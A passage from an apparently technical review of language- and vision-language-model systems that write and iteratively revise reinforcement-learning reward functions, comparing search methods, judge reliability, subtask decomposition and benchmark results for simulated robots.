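ROOT also requires the model planning the next experiment to rely on the measured survival time and movement when they conflict with the video description. A policy whose rollout ends after a few steps counts as failing "even if the video summary suggests otherwise". This protects against obvious mistakes about falling or standing still, but it helps less with questions such as whether a walk looks natural, for which there may be no measurement.

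### What a summary keeps and loses

The first reward in RDA's published package example has 12 components, so three rollouts of 500 steps each would produce 18,000 component values, plus any images. A language model could receive all of them, but it would have to find the few that explain the failure. A summary identifies those few and relates them to the instruction. A statement such as "The torso pushes the package" might correspond to hundreds of logged values, none of which directly describes the torso's role. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices, and summarising the feedback was one of only four that clearly helped.

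Summarising a verdict loses much of the detail, including timing. A humanoid may fall because it was already leaning 40 steps earlier, but a summary that mentions only the fall points to the wrong moment. Summaries can also hide differences between rollouts. If one rollout drifts left and another drifts right, "fails to move straight" describes both but omits that the error has no fixed direction.

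RDA's reports also cover only the finished policy, whereas the component curves in Eureka's reflection cover all of training. Those curves can show that a component was still rising when training stopped, so longer training might solve the problem without changing the code. A policy that needs more training can look the same in its final rollouts as one with a bad reward. The Gran Turismo system keeps this information by including both the written feedback and the component values from every 100 epochs, its unit of training time.

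The model that rewrites the reward receives a summary but not the images, so it cannot check the summary against them. If the judge mistakes a forearm for a hand, the error carries over into the revision. ROOT stores the measurements, critique and reward code from every experiment, and its planning models can retrieve them, which makes some errors recoverable. These models still receive a description of the video rather than the video itself.

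### Why ask the judge more than once?

The same VLM can give different answers to the same question about the same video. In RDA's package task, changing one of the 21 scores from 0.5 to 1 raises a candidate's mean by 0.024, which can change the winner when two candidates are close. MoVLR therefore checks its evaluations with several VLM queries.

Lee and colleagues also use repeated judging in their final evaluation, which is separate from the search. GPT-4.1 rates five videos of each trained policy, four times per video, on how well the policy follows the instruction, using a scale from 1 to 5. They average the 20 ratings and divide by 5 to get what they call the alignment rate, so the lowest possible score is 0.2. To reduce the risk of shared bias, they chose a different model from the one that guides the search.

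Repeated queries reduce only part of the uncertainty. Suppose the judge rates K rollouts m times each, and its random errors are independent. The variance of the average, a measure of how much it would change if the whole evaluation were repeated, is:

```
variance = V_rollout / K  +  V_judge / (K·m)
```

V_rollout measures how much the policy's true quality varies from one rollout to the next, and V_judge measures how much the judge's ratings of the same video vary. Having the judge rate each video more times increases m and shrinks only the second term, while recording more rollouts increases K and shrinks both. With 20 queries, rating 20 videos once each would give a more precise average than rating five videos four times each, provided the policy's behaviour varies between rollouts. The extra videos require more simulation and rendering, but no further training.

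Neither approach removes an error that the judge makes every time. If the camera angle hides the humanoid's hands, querying the judge again won't reveal them. A judge that tends to favour the first of two videos will keep doing so unless the system also swaps their order, as Chen and colleagues did when comparing pairs of images.

Soedarmadji and colleagues argue that the loop limits the damage from bad feedback, because changes based on such feedback usually fail to improve the movement and the system then rejects them. But the same VLM decides whether the movement has improved, so this works only if the VLM can recognise bad results of its own advice. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, repeated judging was not among the four choices that clearly helped.

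## How does the system search for a better reward?

Once the judge has assessed every candidate, the system must choose which reward code to revise and which earlier attempts to show the language model. Each attempt requires a full training run, so poor choices waste hours or days of computation. Some methods keep only the latest winner, while others store every experiment. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six of these methods under the same conditions and found that most performed about equally well.

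### One iteration from start to finish

Most methods follow the same sequence as Eureka: the language model writes candidate rewards, a program checks that the code runs, the computer trains a policy on each working candidate, and the model revises the best reward. Some methods also screen the candidates before training to predict which are worth training on. Others keep several rewards to build on instead of one.

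The code check takes at most a minute. In BIRD, the code has to parse, define a function of the expected form and avoid forbidden commands. It then runs for one step of the environment and must return finite numbers in the right format. The check doesn't test whether the reward suits the task, so a reward for walking away from the package would pass.

Methods differ in how they handle code that fails. In the Gran Turismo system, the language model receives the error message and rewrites the function until it works. ROOT allows a limited number of repairs. If the code still fails, ROOT counts the failure as one of the experiments in its budget and stores it, so the models that plan later experiments can look up what went wrong.

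### Keeping one winner or many

Eureka and RDA search greedily, revising only the best candidate from each iteration. Lee and colleagues ran RDA for five iterations, with four candidates at a time for tabletop tasks and eight for the humanoid.

A greedy search can discard useful parts of lower-scoring rewards. Suppose the best humanoid policy delivers the package with its torso, while a lower-scoring one uses its hands but often falls. The search discards the second policy's reward, including its working term for hand contact. Another weakness, which Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *R2E*, is that Eureka builds on the best candidate from the latest iteration even if every candidate in it is worse than the previous winner. Their method keeps the five best rewards from the whole search and uses different prompts to propose new ideas, stabilise the current best reward and combine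 good ones.

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) had already replaced the single winner with a population of rewards, divided into groups called islands. To create a new reward, it picks an island, favouring those with high average fitness, and then picks parents from that island, again favouring high fitness. Half the time, GPT-4 changes one component of a single parent (mutation). Otherwise, it combines the best components of two parents (crossover). In the package task, crossover could join the hand-contact term from one reward to the balance term from another.

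After training, a new reward joins its island only if its fitness is at least the island's average, so the average never falls. Rewards also occasionally move between islands, which spreads useful components.

In the main version of REvolve, fitness scores come from human judgments. In each generation, ten evaluators each compared 20 pairs of videos, and the Elo system used in chess converted their choices into ratings. An automated version uses a hand-designed score instead. Both versions outperformed the matching version of Eureka at simulated driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand, while training the same number of policies. However, Hazra and colleagues ran only two random seeds, because one generation of 16 driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors.

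### Searching a tree of rewards

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises the search as a tree. Each node holds a reward, a short text explaining its design, the score of the policy trained on it, and the training statistics. A node's children are new rewards that the language model developed from it.

RF-Agent decides what to revise with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of this formula, until it reaches a node without children:

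```
UCT = (Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min)
      + λ · [ √( 2 · ln(N_parent + 1) / N_child ) + v ]
```

Q reflects the scores of a reward and its descendants, and the first line rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. N counts visits, so the square root is larger for a branch the search has rarely tried. The term v comes from the language model's estimate of whether the reward could train an expert-level policy. This estimate is useful on hard tasks, where the first rewards may all score close to zero. The weight λ shrinks during the search, which gradually shifts the focus from trying new branches to improving good ones.

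For example, suppose a parent has ten visits. Child A has a rescaled Q of 1 and eight visits, child B has 0.6 and two visits, and v is the same for both. Leaving v out, the values are:

```
λ = 0.6:   A = 1 + 0.6 · 0.77 = 1.46     B = 0.6 + 0.6 · 1.55 = 1.53
λ = 0.2:   A = 1 + 0.2 · 0.77 = 1.15     B = 0.6 + 0.2 · 1.55 = 0.91
```

Early in the search, RF-Agent would explore the less-tried B. Later it would return to A.

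At the chosen node, the language model receives one of five instructions. It can change the structure of the reward, adjust the weights, borrow components from high-scoring rewards, reason about the sequence of revisions that led to this node, or write something unlike the rewards on other branches. After training the new policies, RF-Agent updates the values further up the tree:

```
Q(parent) ← (1 − η) · Q(parent) + η · (highest Q among its children)
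```

Here η controls the size of the update. A mediocre reward's value can rise if one of its descendants succeeds, which makes the search more likely to return to that branch.

ROOT also stores its experiments in a tree, but language models choose the next node by reading the records. Besides the reward code, measurements and critique, each record holds the trained policy, the planned change and its expected effect. Sadikoglu and colleagues divide the decision among three roles, all played by the same language model:

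- The proposer looks up relevant experiments and suggests a change.
- The critic checks the suggestion against earlier attempts and looks for partial successes that the proposer missed. The two can go back and forth for several rounds.
- The strategist then chooses which earlier reward to revise, writes the plan and updates a shared document of lessons from the search.

If changing the reward for a robot's trot makes the robot fall, the next experiment can return to the earlier reward and try a different change. Records of the other experiments that branched from that reward show which alternatives have already failed. When the budget runs out, ROOT compares the written descriptions of all the policies and returns the policy whose description best matches the request. A wrong description can therefore affect both the search and the final choice.

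*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) leaves even more to the language model. Its system, ARBO, gives an AI agent a folder containing every earlier reward, score, training curve and error message. The agent decides what to read before it writes the next batch of rewards. A separate program, which the agent cannot control, does the training and scoring. Under a simple rule, ARBO tells the agent to start a new line of rewards after several rounds without improvement.

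Li and colleagues built ARBO because they found that other searches left much of their history unused. In a tree search similar to RF-Agent's, run on seven tasks for a pair of robot hands, 77% of the 684 candidate rewards neither improved on the best reward nor appeared in a later prompt. Across ten such tasks, ARBO's mean success rate was 29.9% higher than the average of the methods they compared it with, so its margin over the best of those methods would be smaller.

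### Starting from a trained policy

A humanoid trained from scratch for each candidate reward has to relearn how to stand every time. RDA can avoid this with a warm start, which copies the parameters of the best policy from the previous iteration and continues training under the new reward. In Lee and colleagues' humanoid experiments, each candidate received 10 million training steps. With a warm start in every iteration after the first, the last policy could build on 50 million steps.

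Warm starts make it harder to compare rewards from different iterations. A reward in the fifth iteration may score well partly because its policy has trained for longer, and it might fail to train a policy from scratch. The new policy also starts out with the behavior of the previous best one, such as pushing the package with the humanoid's torso.

ROOT trains every policy from scratch, so differences between policies trained on a reward and on its revision don't come from extra training. In the Gran Turismo system, each new agent starts with untrained parameters but also learns from the recorded experience of the previous best agent. Ma and colleagues train the final agent without this recorded experience.

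### Screening rewards before training

In Gran Turismo, a full training run of 1,500 epochs takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The search uses shorter runs of 300 epochs, which would take about two days at the same speed. Ma and colleagues therefore generate ten rewards in each iteration but train agents on only five.

They choose the five with the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how well a reward agrees with known preferences. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, developed it to help people who design rewards by hand. The calculation needs pairs of recorded trajectories and a judgement of which one in each pair is better. A program computes the candidate reward on both recordings and checks whether the preferred one receives more. This requires no training. If the reward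 agrees with P of the |D| preferences, the version used in Gran Turismo is:

```
σ = (2P − |D|) / |D|
```

A reward that agrees with 8 of 10 preferences scores (16 − 10) / 10 = 0.6. Full agreement gives 1, full disagreement gives −1, and random guessing gives 0 on average. Muslimani and colleagues' original formula also allows for ties:

```
σ = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X) · (P + Q + Y) )
```

Q is the number of disagreements, X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgement. Without ties, the two formulas give the same result.

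The coefficient counts every disagreement equally, however serious it is. Muslimani and colleagues describe a driving reward that gives a safe trip a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car. Suppose a person would rather leave the car parked but agrees with the rest of the ranking. The reward then matches five of the six comparisons among these four options and scores (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67, although maximising it could produce a dangerous driver.

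The coefficient does help people choose and tune rewards. In a study of 11 practitioners by Muslimani and colleagues, participants picked rewards that produced good policies 41% more often when they had the coefficient. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) found that when people used it to tune rewards themselves, their policies succeeded more often and they reported a 30% lower mental workload, though they still went through 40 revisions.

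The filter was less useful in Gran Turismo, where the preferences came from the VLM. Ma and colleagues pooled 400 preferences from their experiments and tested how well smaller samples predicted which agents the VLM would prefer after training. The predictions became clearly better than guessing only at around 100 preferences. Each search collected ten preferences per iteration and ran for at most four iterations, so the filter had none in the first iteration and at most 30 by the last. They concluded that the filter probably contributed little to their results, and they suggest collecting preferences before the search begins or running larger searches.

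Demonstrations did not solve the shortage of data during the development of ERA-U. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used recordings of a scripted expert that could already do the task. Before training, each candidate was checked to confirm that it gave the expert more reward than a policy acting at random. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates, so it was removed. An expert and a random policy behave so differently that almost any sensible reward gives the expert more, so the check can't help the search choose the sensible reward that will train the best policy.

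### Six methods under the same conditions

Papers on reward design usually test a new method with their own choice of language model, simulator, learning algorithm and budget. BIRD removes many of these differences. It describes each method in a short configuration file, with one setting per choice, such as how to select a winner or whether to use warm starts. Methods that make the same choice run the same code. For example, Eureka and RDA use different scores but share the code that ranks candidates, so details such as tie-breaking can't affect the comparison.

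The researchers tested six published methods on 21 simulated tasks. Ten tasks used a robot arm in Meta-World, five were simple control tasks in MuJoCo, and two came from HumanoidBench. The other four came from Assistax, where a robot helps a person with care tasks such as feeding. Besides the methods already described, the researchers tested R\*, which extends Eureka by moving components between rewards and fitting their numerical settings, and CARD, which writes one reward at a time to save computation. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Within each group of tasks, all methods used the same learning algorithm.

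| Method | Candidates per iteration (original paper) | Iterations (original paper) | Policies trained per search | What ranks the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 8 (16) | 5 (5) | 40 | Success check or reference reward |
| REvolve, automated | 8 (16) | 5 (7) | 40 | Success check or reference reward |
| RF-Agent | 8 (8) | 5 (11) | 40 | Success check or reference reward |
| R\* | 8 (16) | 5 (5) | 40 | Success check or reference reward |
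| RDA | 8 (4) | 5 (5) | 40 | VLM rating |
| CARD | 1 (1) | 5 (3) | 4 | No ranking |

REvolve performed best in every group of tasks except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. None of the other methods consistently outperformed another by more than the statistical uncertainty. CARD, which ran only on Meta-World and MuJoCo, did worse than the rest, but by less than the researchers expected from a method with a tenth of the training.

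The comparison doesn't show why REvolve did well, because its configuration differed from Eureka's in several ways, including how it described the environment to the language model. Its islands were also reduced from 13 to three, because eight candidates per iteration would have left most islands with a single member. RDA is even harder to compare with the others because it was the only one of the six to use warm starts and the only one to rank its candidates by a VLM's rating.

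Other papers report larger differences and a different ranking. On six tasks in the IsaacGym simulator, Chang and colleagues measured average scores of 2.15 for RF-Agent, 1.85 for REvolve and 1.46 for Eureka. On this scale, a sparse reward scores 0 and the benchmark's hand-written reward scores 1. Gao and colleagues also found that RF-Agent scored highest when GPT-4o wrote the rewards, with 2.68 compared with 2.03 for REvolve and 2.00 for Eureka.

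Based on both papers' figures, roughly four-fifths of RF-Agent's lead over Eureka comes from one task, in which a robot arm has to open a cabinet drawer. The hand-written reward scores only about 0.1 on this task, and dividing by such a small number turns RF-Agent's raw score of 0.79 in Gao and colleagues' test into 10.7 on the normalised scale. RF-Agent still came out ahead on most of the other tasks, but by much less than the averages suggest.

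The language model may matter too. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, RF-Agent's average was 2.7 times Eureka's, compared with 1.3 times with GPT-4o. A stronger model might write good rewards without an elaborate search, which would help explain the small differences with Claude Opus 5. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* cannot settle this because its experiments did not vary the model that writes the rewards or the one that judges the policies. Its experiments also covered only simulated robots, so the ranking may not hold for games, traffic control or other uses of reinforcement learning.

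### Which design choices help?

The researchers next tested 30 individual choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever they applied. They used nine tasks from Meta-World and MuJoCo, with five random seeds for each combination. To compare tasks with different scales, they divided each change in benchmark score by the standard deviation of the original methods on that task. Four choices clearly helped:

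- **Keeping the best checkpoint.** A policy can get worse late in training. This choice evaluates the saved version that earned the most under its own candidate reward, instead of the final version.
- **Summarising the feedback.** The language model receives a short summary of the evaluation.
- **Ranking by task success.** The search selects the reward whose policy succeeds most often.
- **Including four turns of history.** The prompt contains the last four turns of the exchange with the language model.

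Ranking by task success requires a success check, so an unsupervised search can't use it. The other three need no benchmark score.

Many of the more elaborate ideas showed no clear benefit, including warm starts, a population of 16 surviving rewards, and a search with two islands. Revising the best reward from the whole search showed no clear benefit either, although it directly addresses the weakness that Chang and colleagues identified in Eureka. The islands result makes it less likely that islands alone explain REvolve's lead, but adding two islands to another method does not reproduce REvolve's full procedure.

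With only nine tasks, the tests could easily miss a small but real improvement. Testing 30 choices also risks false positives. Even if none of the choices had any effect, about one would be expected to show a benefit by chance, using 95% confidence intervals. Four choices showed a benefit, which is more than expected by chance, but one of them could be a fluke. Still, the researchers built ERA-U and its supervised version, ERA-S, mostly from simple choices like these, and both ranked above all six published methods.

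### More candidates or more iterations?

With a budget of 80 policies, the system can run one round of 80 candidates, 80 rounds of one, or anything in between. A wide search tries many independent ideas, while a deep search gives the language model more chances to learn from feedback. The researchers tested this trade-off by running Eureka with different combinations of rounds and candidates per round on the ten Meta-World tasks.

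With a budget of 16 candidates, how they were divided into rounds made little difference on seven of the tasks. On three harder ones (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round of 16 did worst, and more rounds improved the results. Feedback was therefore useful mainly where the first attempts hadn't already solved the task.

The researchers also tried different ways of dividing 80 candidates among rounds. One schedule used rounds of 40, 20, 10, 5 and 5, and another used the reverse order. Averaged over all ten tasks, both schedules came within two percentage points of a single round of 80, which uses no feedback. On the three hardest tasks, the schedule that started with the small rounds beat the single round by six points.

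These results suggest a different reading of Li and colleagues' 77% figure. A candidate that never appears in a later prompt may still be useful, because each additional attempt is another chance to find a good reward. But the wide search worked well here partly because Eureka could use the success rate to pick the best of 80 policies. A system like RDA would have to rely on its VLM to pick it.

The best arrangement may also depend on the budget. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) tested three search methods that use language models to improve programs, on five optimisation tasks outside reward design. The best balance between width and depth changed with the budget, and so did the ranking of the methods. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single starting point was the best with 40 starting points. REvolve's lead with 40 policies per search might therefore disappear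 with 400.

Later iterations bring smaller gains. Hazra and colleagues saw improvement level off by the fifth generation, and BIRD's experiments also showed diminishing returns. The researchers suggest this happens because most rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights without changing the structure. For example, a search that starts with terms for distance, balance and height may use its remaining iterations to adjust how much each one counts.

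Results from Gran Turismo support this explanation. Ma and colleagues compared their generated rewards with the best one they found. After they adjusted the weights to match the rewards as closely as possible, the average correlation was nearly 1, so the rewards differed mainly in how they weighted similar components.

BIRD's own measurements are harder to interpret. BIRD measured how far the best reward in each iteration was from a hidden, human-written reference reward. A distance of 0 means that both rewards lead to the same best policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. Over five iterations on Meta-World, the average distance rose slightly for all four methods measured. This is consistent with small revisions, but a reward could also change a great deal and stay just as far from the reference. The distance also had almost no relation to how well the policies performed, so a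 search can improve a policy without getting closer to the reference reward.

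## What does breaking a task into subtasks add?

If later revisions mostly adjust weights, their success depends heavily on which weight the language model changes. RDA narrows the choice by dividing the instruction into subtasks, each with its own part of the reward and its own score from the judge. This makes a fault easier to trace to a line of code, but whether it produces better policies is less certain. The clearest gains come from systems that also track which subtask the robot has reached and pass that information to the policy.

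### From an instruction to a list

Before writing any reward, RDA's VLM receives the instruction, the environment's code with its success condition, and a picture of the scene. It is prompted to list the fewest subtasks that describe the essential behaviour, about five for a simple task and ten for a long one. Each subtask must be a measurable phase of progress, so "plan a path" doesn't qualify. For the charger task, the VLM listed five subtasks: position the gripper above the charger, grasp it, lift it, align it with the socket, and insert it.

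The VLM then writes reward code as a weighted sum, with a component r for each of the J subtasks:

```
R = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + w_J·r_J        (each r between 0 and 1)
```

In practice, reward components don't match subtasks one to one. The first package reward that Lee and colleagues print has 12 components for seven subtasks, including two for standing upright, several for pushing and a large bonus for success.

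After each iteration, the VLM reads the summary of the best candidate and either keeps the list or rewords one subtask, the one that contributed most to the unintended behaviour. The number of subtasks must stay the same, so each keeps an equal share of the mean score. But if the first list missed a requirement, the VLM can only add it to an existing subtask, and the two then share a score.

Rewording a subtask also changes the standard for scoring it. A humanoid that leans on the box might get 0.5 for "place both hands on the box" and 0 under a stricter wording. Scores from different iterations are therefore not strictly comparable, although RDA returns the best reward from the whole search.

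### One revision of the package reward

In the package rollout described earlier, the humanoid leaned its torso on the box, and the judge gave the hand-contact subtask 0.5. According to RDA's diagnosis, the reward for moving the box forward outweighed the reward for using the hands. The VLM first reworded the subtask, changing it from both hands on the rear face with firm contact to both palms flat on that face with continuous contact "as the interface for pushing".

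The VLM then revised the code to calculate a contact score for each hand and multiply two other rewards by the lower score:

```
contact  = min(left-hand score, right-hand score)
forward  = (reward for the box's forward speed) · contact
progress = (reward for closeness to the target) · contact
```

It also raised the weight on hand contact and lowered the weight on forward speed. Taking the minimum of the two hands' scores stops one hand from making up for the other. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, but their minimum is 0.1.

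The first printed reward already multiplied forward speed by the average hand contact, but it rewarded closeness to the target no matter which part of the body moved the box. The judge's report lists components that this code doesn't contain, so the printed code and the rollout probably come from different candidates.

On this task, the success rate reached 100% early in the search, when the instruction-following score was still 0.30. By the end, that score had risen to 0.68.

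In the charger task, a policy could satisfy "align the plug with the socket" by hovering in front of the socket, so the VLM reworded the subtask to require gentle contact at the opening. It also added a reward component for the last centimetre, multiplied by a measure of the plug's alignment. With perfect alignment, this component is below 0.01 at a distance of 5 centimetres, 0.37 at 1 centimetre and 0.61 at 5 millimetres, the largest distance that counts as success.

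### Adding a term or multiplying by it

Gating means multiplying one reward by another, so that the first contributes only when the second is high. The invented values below show why this can work better than adding the two rewards. Contact c and forward motion f both lie between 0 and 1, and contact has a weight of 0.3.

| Behaviour | c | f | Added: 0.3c + f | Gated: 0.3c + c·f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
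| Push with the torso | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Push with both hands | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Hold the box without pushing | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When the reward terms are added together, pushing with the torso earns the most reward because its speed makes up for the missing contact. A contact weight above 0.57 would make the two-handed push earn more than the torso push, but above 2.5 the humanoid would earn more by holding the box still, so the designer has to find a weight between those limits. With the gate, the two-handed push beats the torso push at any contact weight, even zero, so the designer only has to keep the weight below 2.

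Gating makes exploration harder. Suppose an untrained humanoid has a contact score of 0.02 and stumbles into the box, raising f from 0 to 0.3. The added version gives a reward of 0.3 for this and the gated version gives 0.006, so with gating the agent learns almost nothing from the accident. In RDA's revised code, a hand one metre from the centre of the box's rear face scores less than 0.01. The gated rewards therefore stay close to zero until another term brings the humanoid to the box. A warm start reduces this problem, because a policy that already leans on the box has some hand contact to build on.

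Gating also spreads any flaw in the contact score to the rewards that the score multiplies. In the earlier example, two hands placed flat on the box can score as little as 0.5. A sensible two-handed push would then lose half of its forward reward, and the policy would earn more by bringing the hands together, which isn't part of the instruction.

### Why smaller steps should be easier to learn

The usual argument for subtasks is that they make credit assignment easier, the problem of working out which of many earlier actions led to a reward. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) argues that a reward given only at the end provides little information about the actions along the way, while subgoals turn one long problem into a series of short ones.

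In the package task, the success bonus is 8 and the discount factor is 0.98, so a bonus 200 steps away is worth only 0.14 now, less than the 0.15 reward for a single step of perfect hand contact. Subtasks also help exploration. If a task has five subtasks and an untrained agent has a 10% chance of completing each one, it will finish the whole task once in 100,000 attempts but complete the first subtask once in ten.

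Any dense reward gives partial credit, including those that Eureka writes without a list of subtasks. The list adds a check that every part of the instruction has a reward, and a separate score for each part, which helps the language model find the faulty one. When Lee and colleagues added subtasks to their system, its success rate on the charger task rose, which they attribute to better credit assignment.

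The agent needs guidance within each subtask as well as a reward for completing it. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on 75 simulated manipulation tasks. The average success rate was 8.8% with a reward only for final success and 11.8% with a reward for each completed subtask.

### When subtasks compete

In RDA's basketball task, the humanoid has to catch a ball and throw it into the basket. Lee and colleagues consistently found that the rewards for catching made the humanoid explore throwing less.

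Suppose, for example, that an agent receives a reward of 0.2 for each step it holds a ball and 8 for making a basket. With a discount factor of 0.98 and hundreds of steps left, holding the ball is worth about 0.2 / (1 − 0.98) = 10, more than the 8 from a successful throw. Raising the basket reward to 100 would make a successful throw worthwhile, but if early throws go in once in 20 attempts, each is worth only 5 on average. The agent would then stop throwing before it became good at it.

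Lee and colleagues suggest telling the policy which subtask it is on. Zhang and colleagues' system, RoboStep, does this, and it also switches the reward. A VLM writes the steps and a reward for each. At any moment, the agent receives only:

- the reward for progress in the current step;
- a reward for conditions it must preserve, such as keeping its grip;
- a one-time bonus when it completes the step;
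- safety terms that apply throughout.

In the basketball example, the reward for catching would end once the humanoid had the ball, so the humanoid would no longer be rewarded for holding on to the ball instead of throwing it.

Zhang and colleagues kept the same reward components but varied whether the components were active one step at a time and whether the policy received the number of the current step. The figures are average success rates on selected tasks from three benchmarks.

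| | Policy knows the step | Policy doesn't know the step |
|---|---|---|
| One step's reward at a time | 67.8% | 46.9% |
| All steps' rewards at once | 42.8% | 40.2% |

The large gain came from combining two changes: switching rewards with each subtask and including the current subtask in the policy's input. On Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, switching rewards without that input scored 46.4%, lower than the 53.0% from leaving all the rewards on. Without the input, the same observation can earn different rewards depending on the subtask, and the policy has no information about which one is active. On SoftGym's cloth and liquid tasks, all four versions scored between 44% and 50%.

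The advantage also appeared in longer tasks. In a test that involved moving several objects one after another, a version without step tracking learned to move one object but failed on longer sequences. Policies trained with steps kept a high success rate with up to ten objects, or 30 steps.

A strict order can be a poor fit when the order of some steps doesn't matter. *StructRL* (2026) therefore uses a language model to group kitchen subtasks into stages. The robot must finish each stage before starting the next, but it can complete the subtasks within a stage in any order.

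### Does the list itself help?

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* separately tested two ideas from RDA, putting a list of subtasks in the prompt and revising that list alongside the reward. Neither was among the four choices that clearly helped. ERA-U still uses a subtask list and gives feedback on each subtask, both taken from RDA. All 24 configurations tried during its development kept these features, so ERA-U's high ranking is not evidence that they help.

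The tasks may explain part of this result. Six came from Meta-World, three from MuJoCo, and none from *HumanoidBench*. Reaching a point is a single step, while hopping and swimming are repeated movements without a sequence of subgoals. A list of subtasks can add little to tasks like these, compared with the package task, which has seven subtasks.

The measure matters too. The ablation compared benchmark scores, which can miss an improvement in how the robot performs a task.

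A strong language model may also divide up the task without being told to. In the button-pressing example from the same study, Eureka had no list of subtasks, but its reward had separate components for reaching, pressing and centring. Adding a list to the prompt would then mostly repeat what the model had worked out.

Task length can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also found a large difference on Meta-World (92.2% with step tracking and 53.0% with neither switching nor the step number). The interventions also differed, because putting a list in the prompt changes the reward-writing model's input, whereas RoboStep changes which reward is active and what the policy observes. RoboStep's comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because it adds together components designed to work one at a time, which probably makes a worse reward than one written as a whole. Even so, the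 evidence for tracking steps during training is stronger than the evidence for listing them in a prompt.

### A VLM that checks each step

Step tracking requires deciding when a step is complete. In the four-way comparison, RoboStep used rules based on the simulator's exact measurements. Such rules are hard to write for cloth or liquids, and a real robot often lacks the measurements. The full system therefore shows a VLM the first and current frames, sometimes with recent ones in between, and asks whether the robot has finished the current step.

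Across the 75 tasks, the average success rate was 58.8% with rules and 49.0% with the VLM. The VLM did better on liquids (51.9% compared with 39.5%) and slightly better on soft objects, although SoftGym supplied only six tasks. The best of five methods that used VLMs to estimate progress through the whole task averaged 11.8%.

Accepting an incomplete step does more damage than rejecting a completed one. When Zhang and colleagues added artificial errors on Meta-World tasks, accepting 30% of incomplete steps cut the success rate from 94.0% to 21.8%. Rejecting 30% of completed steps cut it only to 66.0%, because the system could check again later. A false acceptance gives the agent the bonus and moves it on to a step it isn't ready for. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same failure when the robot's grip wasn't checked, with the reward moving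 to the next stage before the robot had a secure hold.

Checking more often can lower the success rate, because each check gives the VLM another chance to accept an incomplete step. If it does so wrongly 5% of the time, ten independent checks give a 40% chance of at least one false acceptance. On Meta-World, policies succeeded 12.7% of the time with a check every 16 steps and 31.4% with one every 128 steps. RDA's judge avoids this problem because it evaluates only finished policies, but it can't switch the reward while the robot is learning.

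Splitting a task can also make progress easier to judge. *RM-VLM* (2026) tested this on 200 recordings of an agent that reaches a triangle and then a circle. A VLM saw the frames in random order and estimated the progress in each. A frame of the agent between the two shapes doesn't show whether it has already visited the triangle. Judging the whole task at once scored 0.54, where 1 means that the estimates rise in the true order of the frames. The score rose to 0.99 when the VLM was used to find the moment the agent reached the triangle and the two parts were then judged separately. When the agent could reach either a red object or a triangle, asking about each option separately raised the score only from 0.93 to 0.94.

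The current step can also move backwards. Zhang and colleagues disturbed trained policies partway through four tasks, undoing some of their progress. The policies recovered and finished 76.0% of the time when the VLM re-estimated the step, but only 1.5% of the time when the step number stayed fixed.

### Choosing what to practise next

Dividing a task into subtasks can be combined with a curriculum, which arranges the situations or tasks in which an agent practises. *RMTL* (2026) replaced a single description of a finished grasp with separate prompts for approaching, aligning and grasping, which turned an almost flat VLM reward into one that rose as the robot progressed. This was still not enough to get learning started from random positions, so the robot first had to practise from positions close to the goal, then from positions progressively further away.

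Subgoals can also be chosen during training rather than listed in advance. In *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025), the VLM picks states the agent has already reached that seem closer to completing the instruction, then ranks them by comparing pairs. The agent then tries to get close to the top-ranked state. Unlike RDA's fixed-length list, this process can add new subgoals throughout training.

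Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, used a VLM to choose whole tasks for agents that controlled teams of soldiers in battles from the video game StarCraft. After each round of training, the VLM received a recording of a battle, the win rate and a list of earlier tasks, then chose the next battle to practise. After 16 tasks, the researchers trained the agents further on three types of battle that no curriculum had included, then measured their win rates.

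| New battle | VLM with video | Same VLM without video | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 76% | 21% | 59% |
| 10 Marines against 11 | 53% | 51% | 49% |

Teams trained with two standard methods that choose tasks by a numerical score won at most 4% of these battles. In one training run, the team never won, but the video showed it outnumbering its enemies before losing to the last one. The win rate of zero didn't reflect this progress. The VLM chose to continue with the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

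Each result with video is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, so the lead over random choice in the second battle is not reliable. The random curricula also spent about 70% of their tasks on battles with Marines, while the video-based ones included Marines only once, so some of the video-based curricula's advantage with Stalkers and Zealots may come from more relevant practice. More relevant practice is less likely to explain the gap between the VLM with and without video, because only about 15% of the tasks chosen without video included Marines.

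## Do the rewards found this way beat hand-written ones?

Generated rewards usually beat the ones that come with benchmarks. There is less evidence on how they compare with rewards that experts tuned for one application, and the results are mixed. The best test so far is in Gran Turismo, where three of ten searches produced a better racing agent than the experts' reward did.

### What a fair comparison needs

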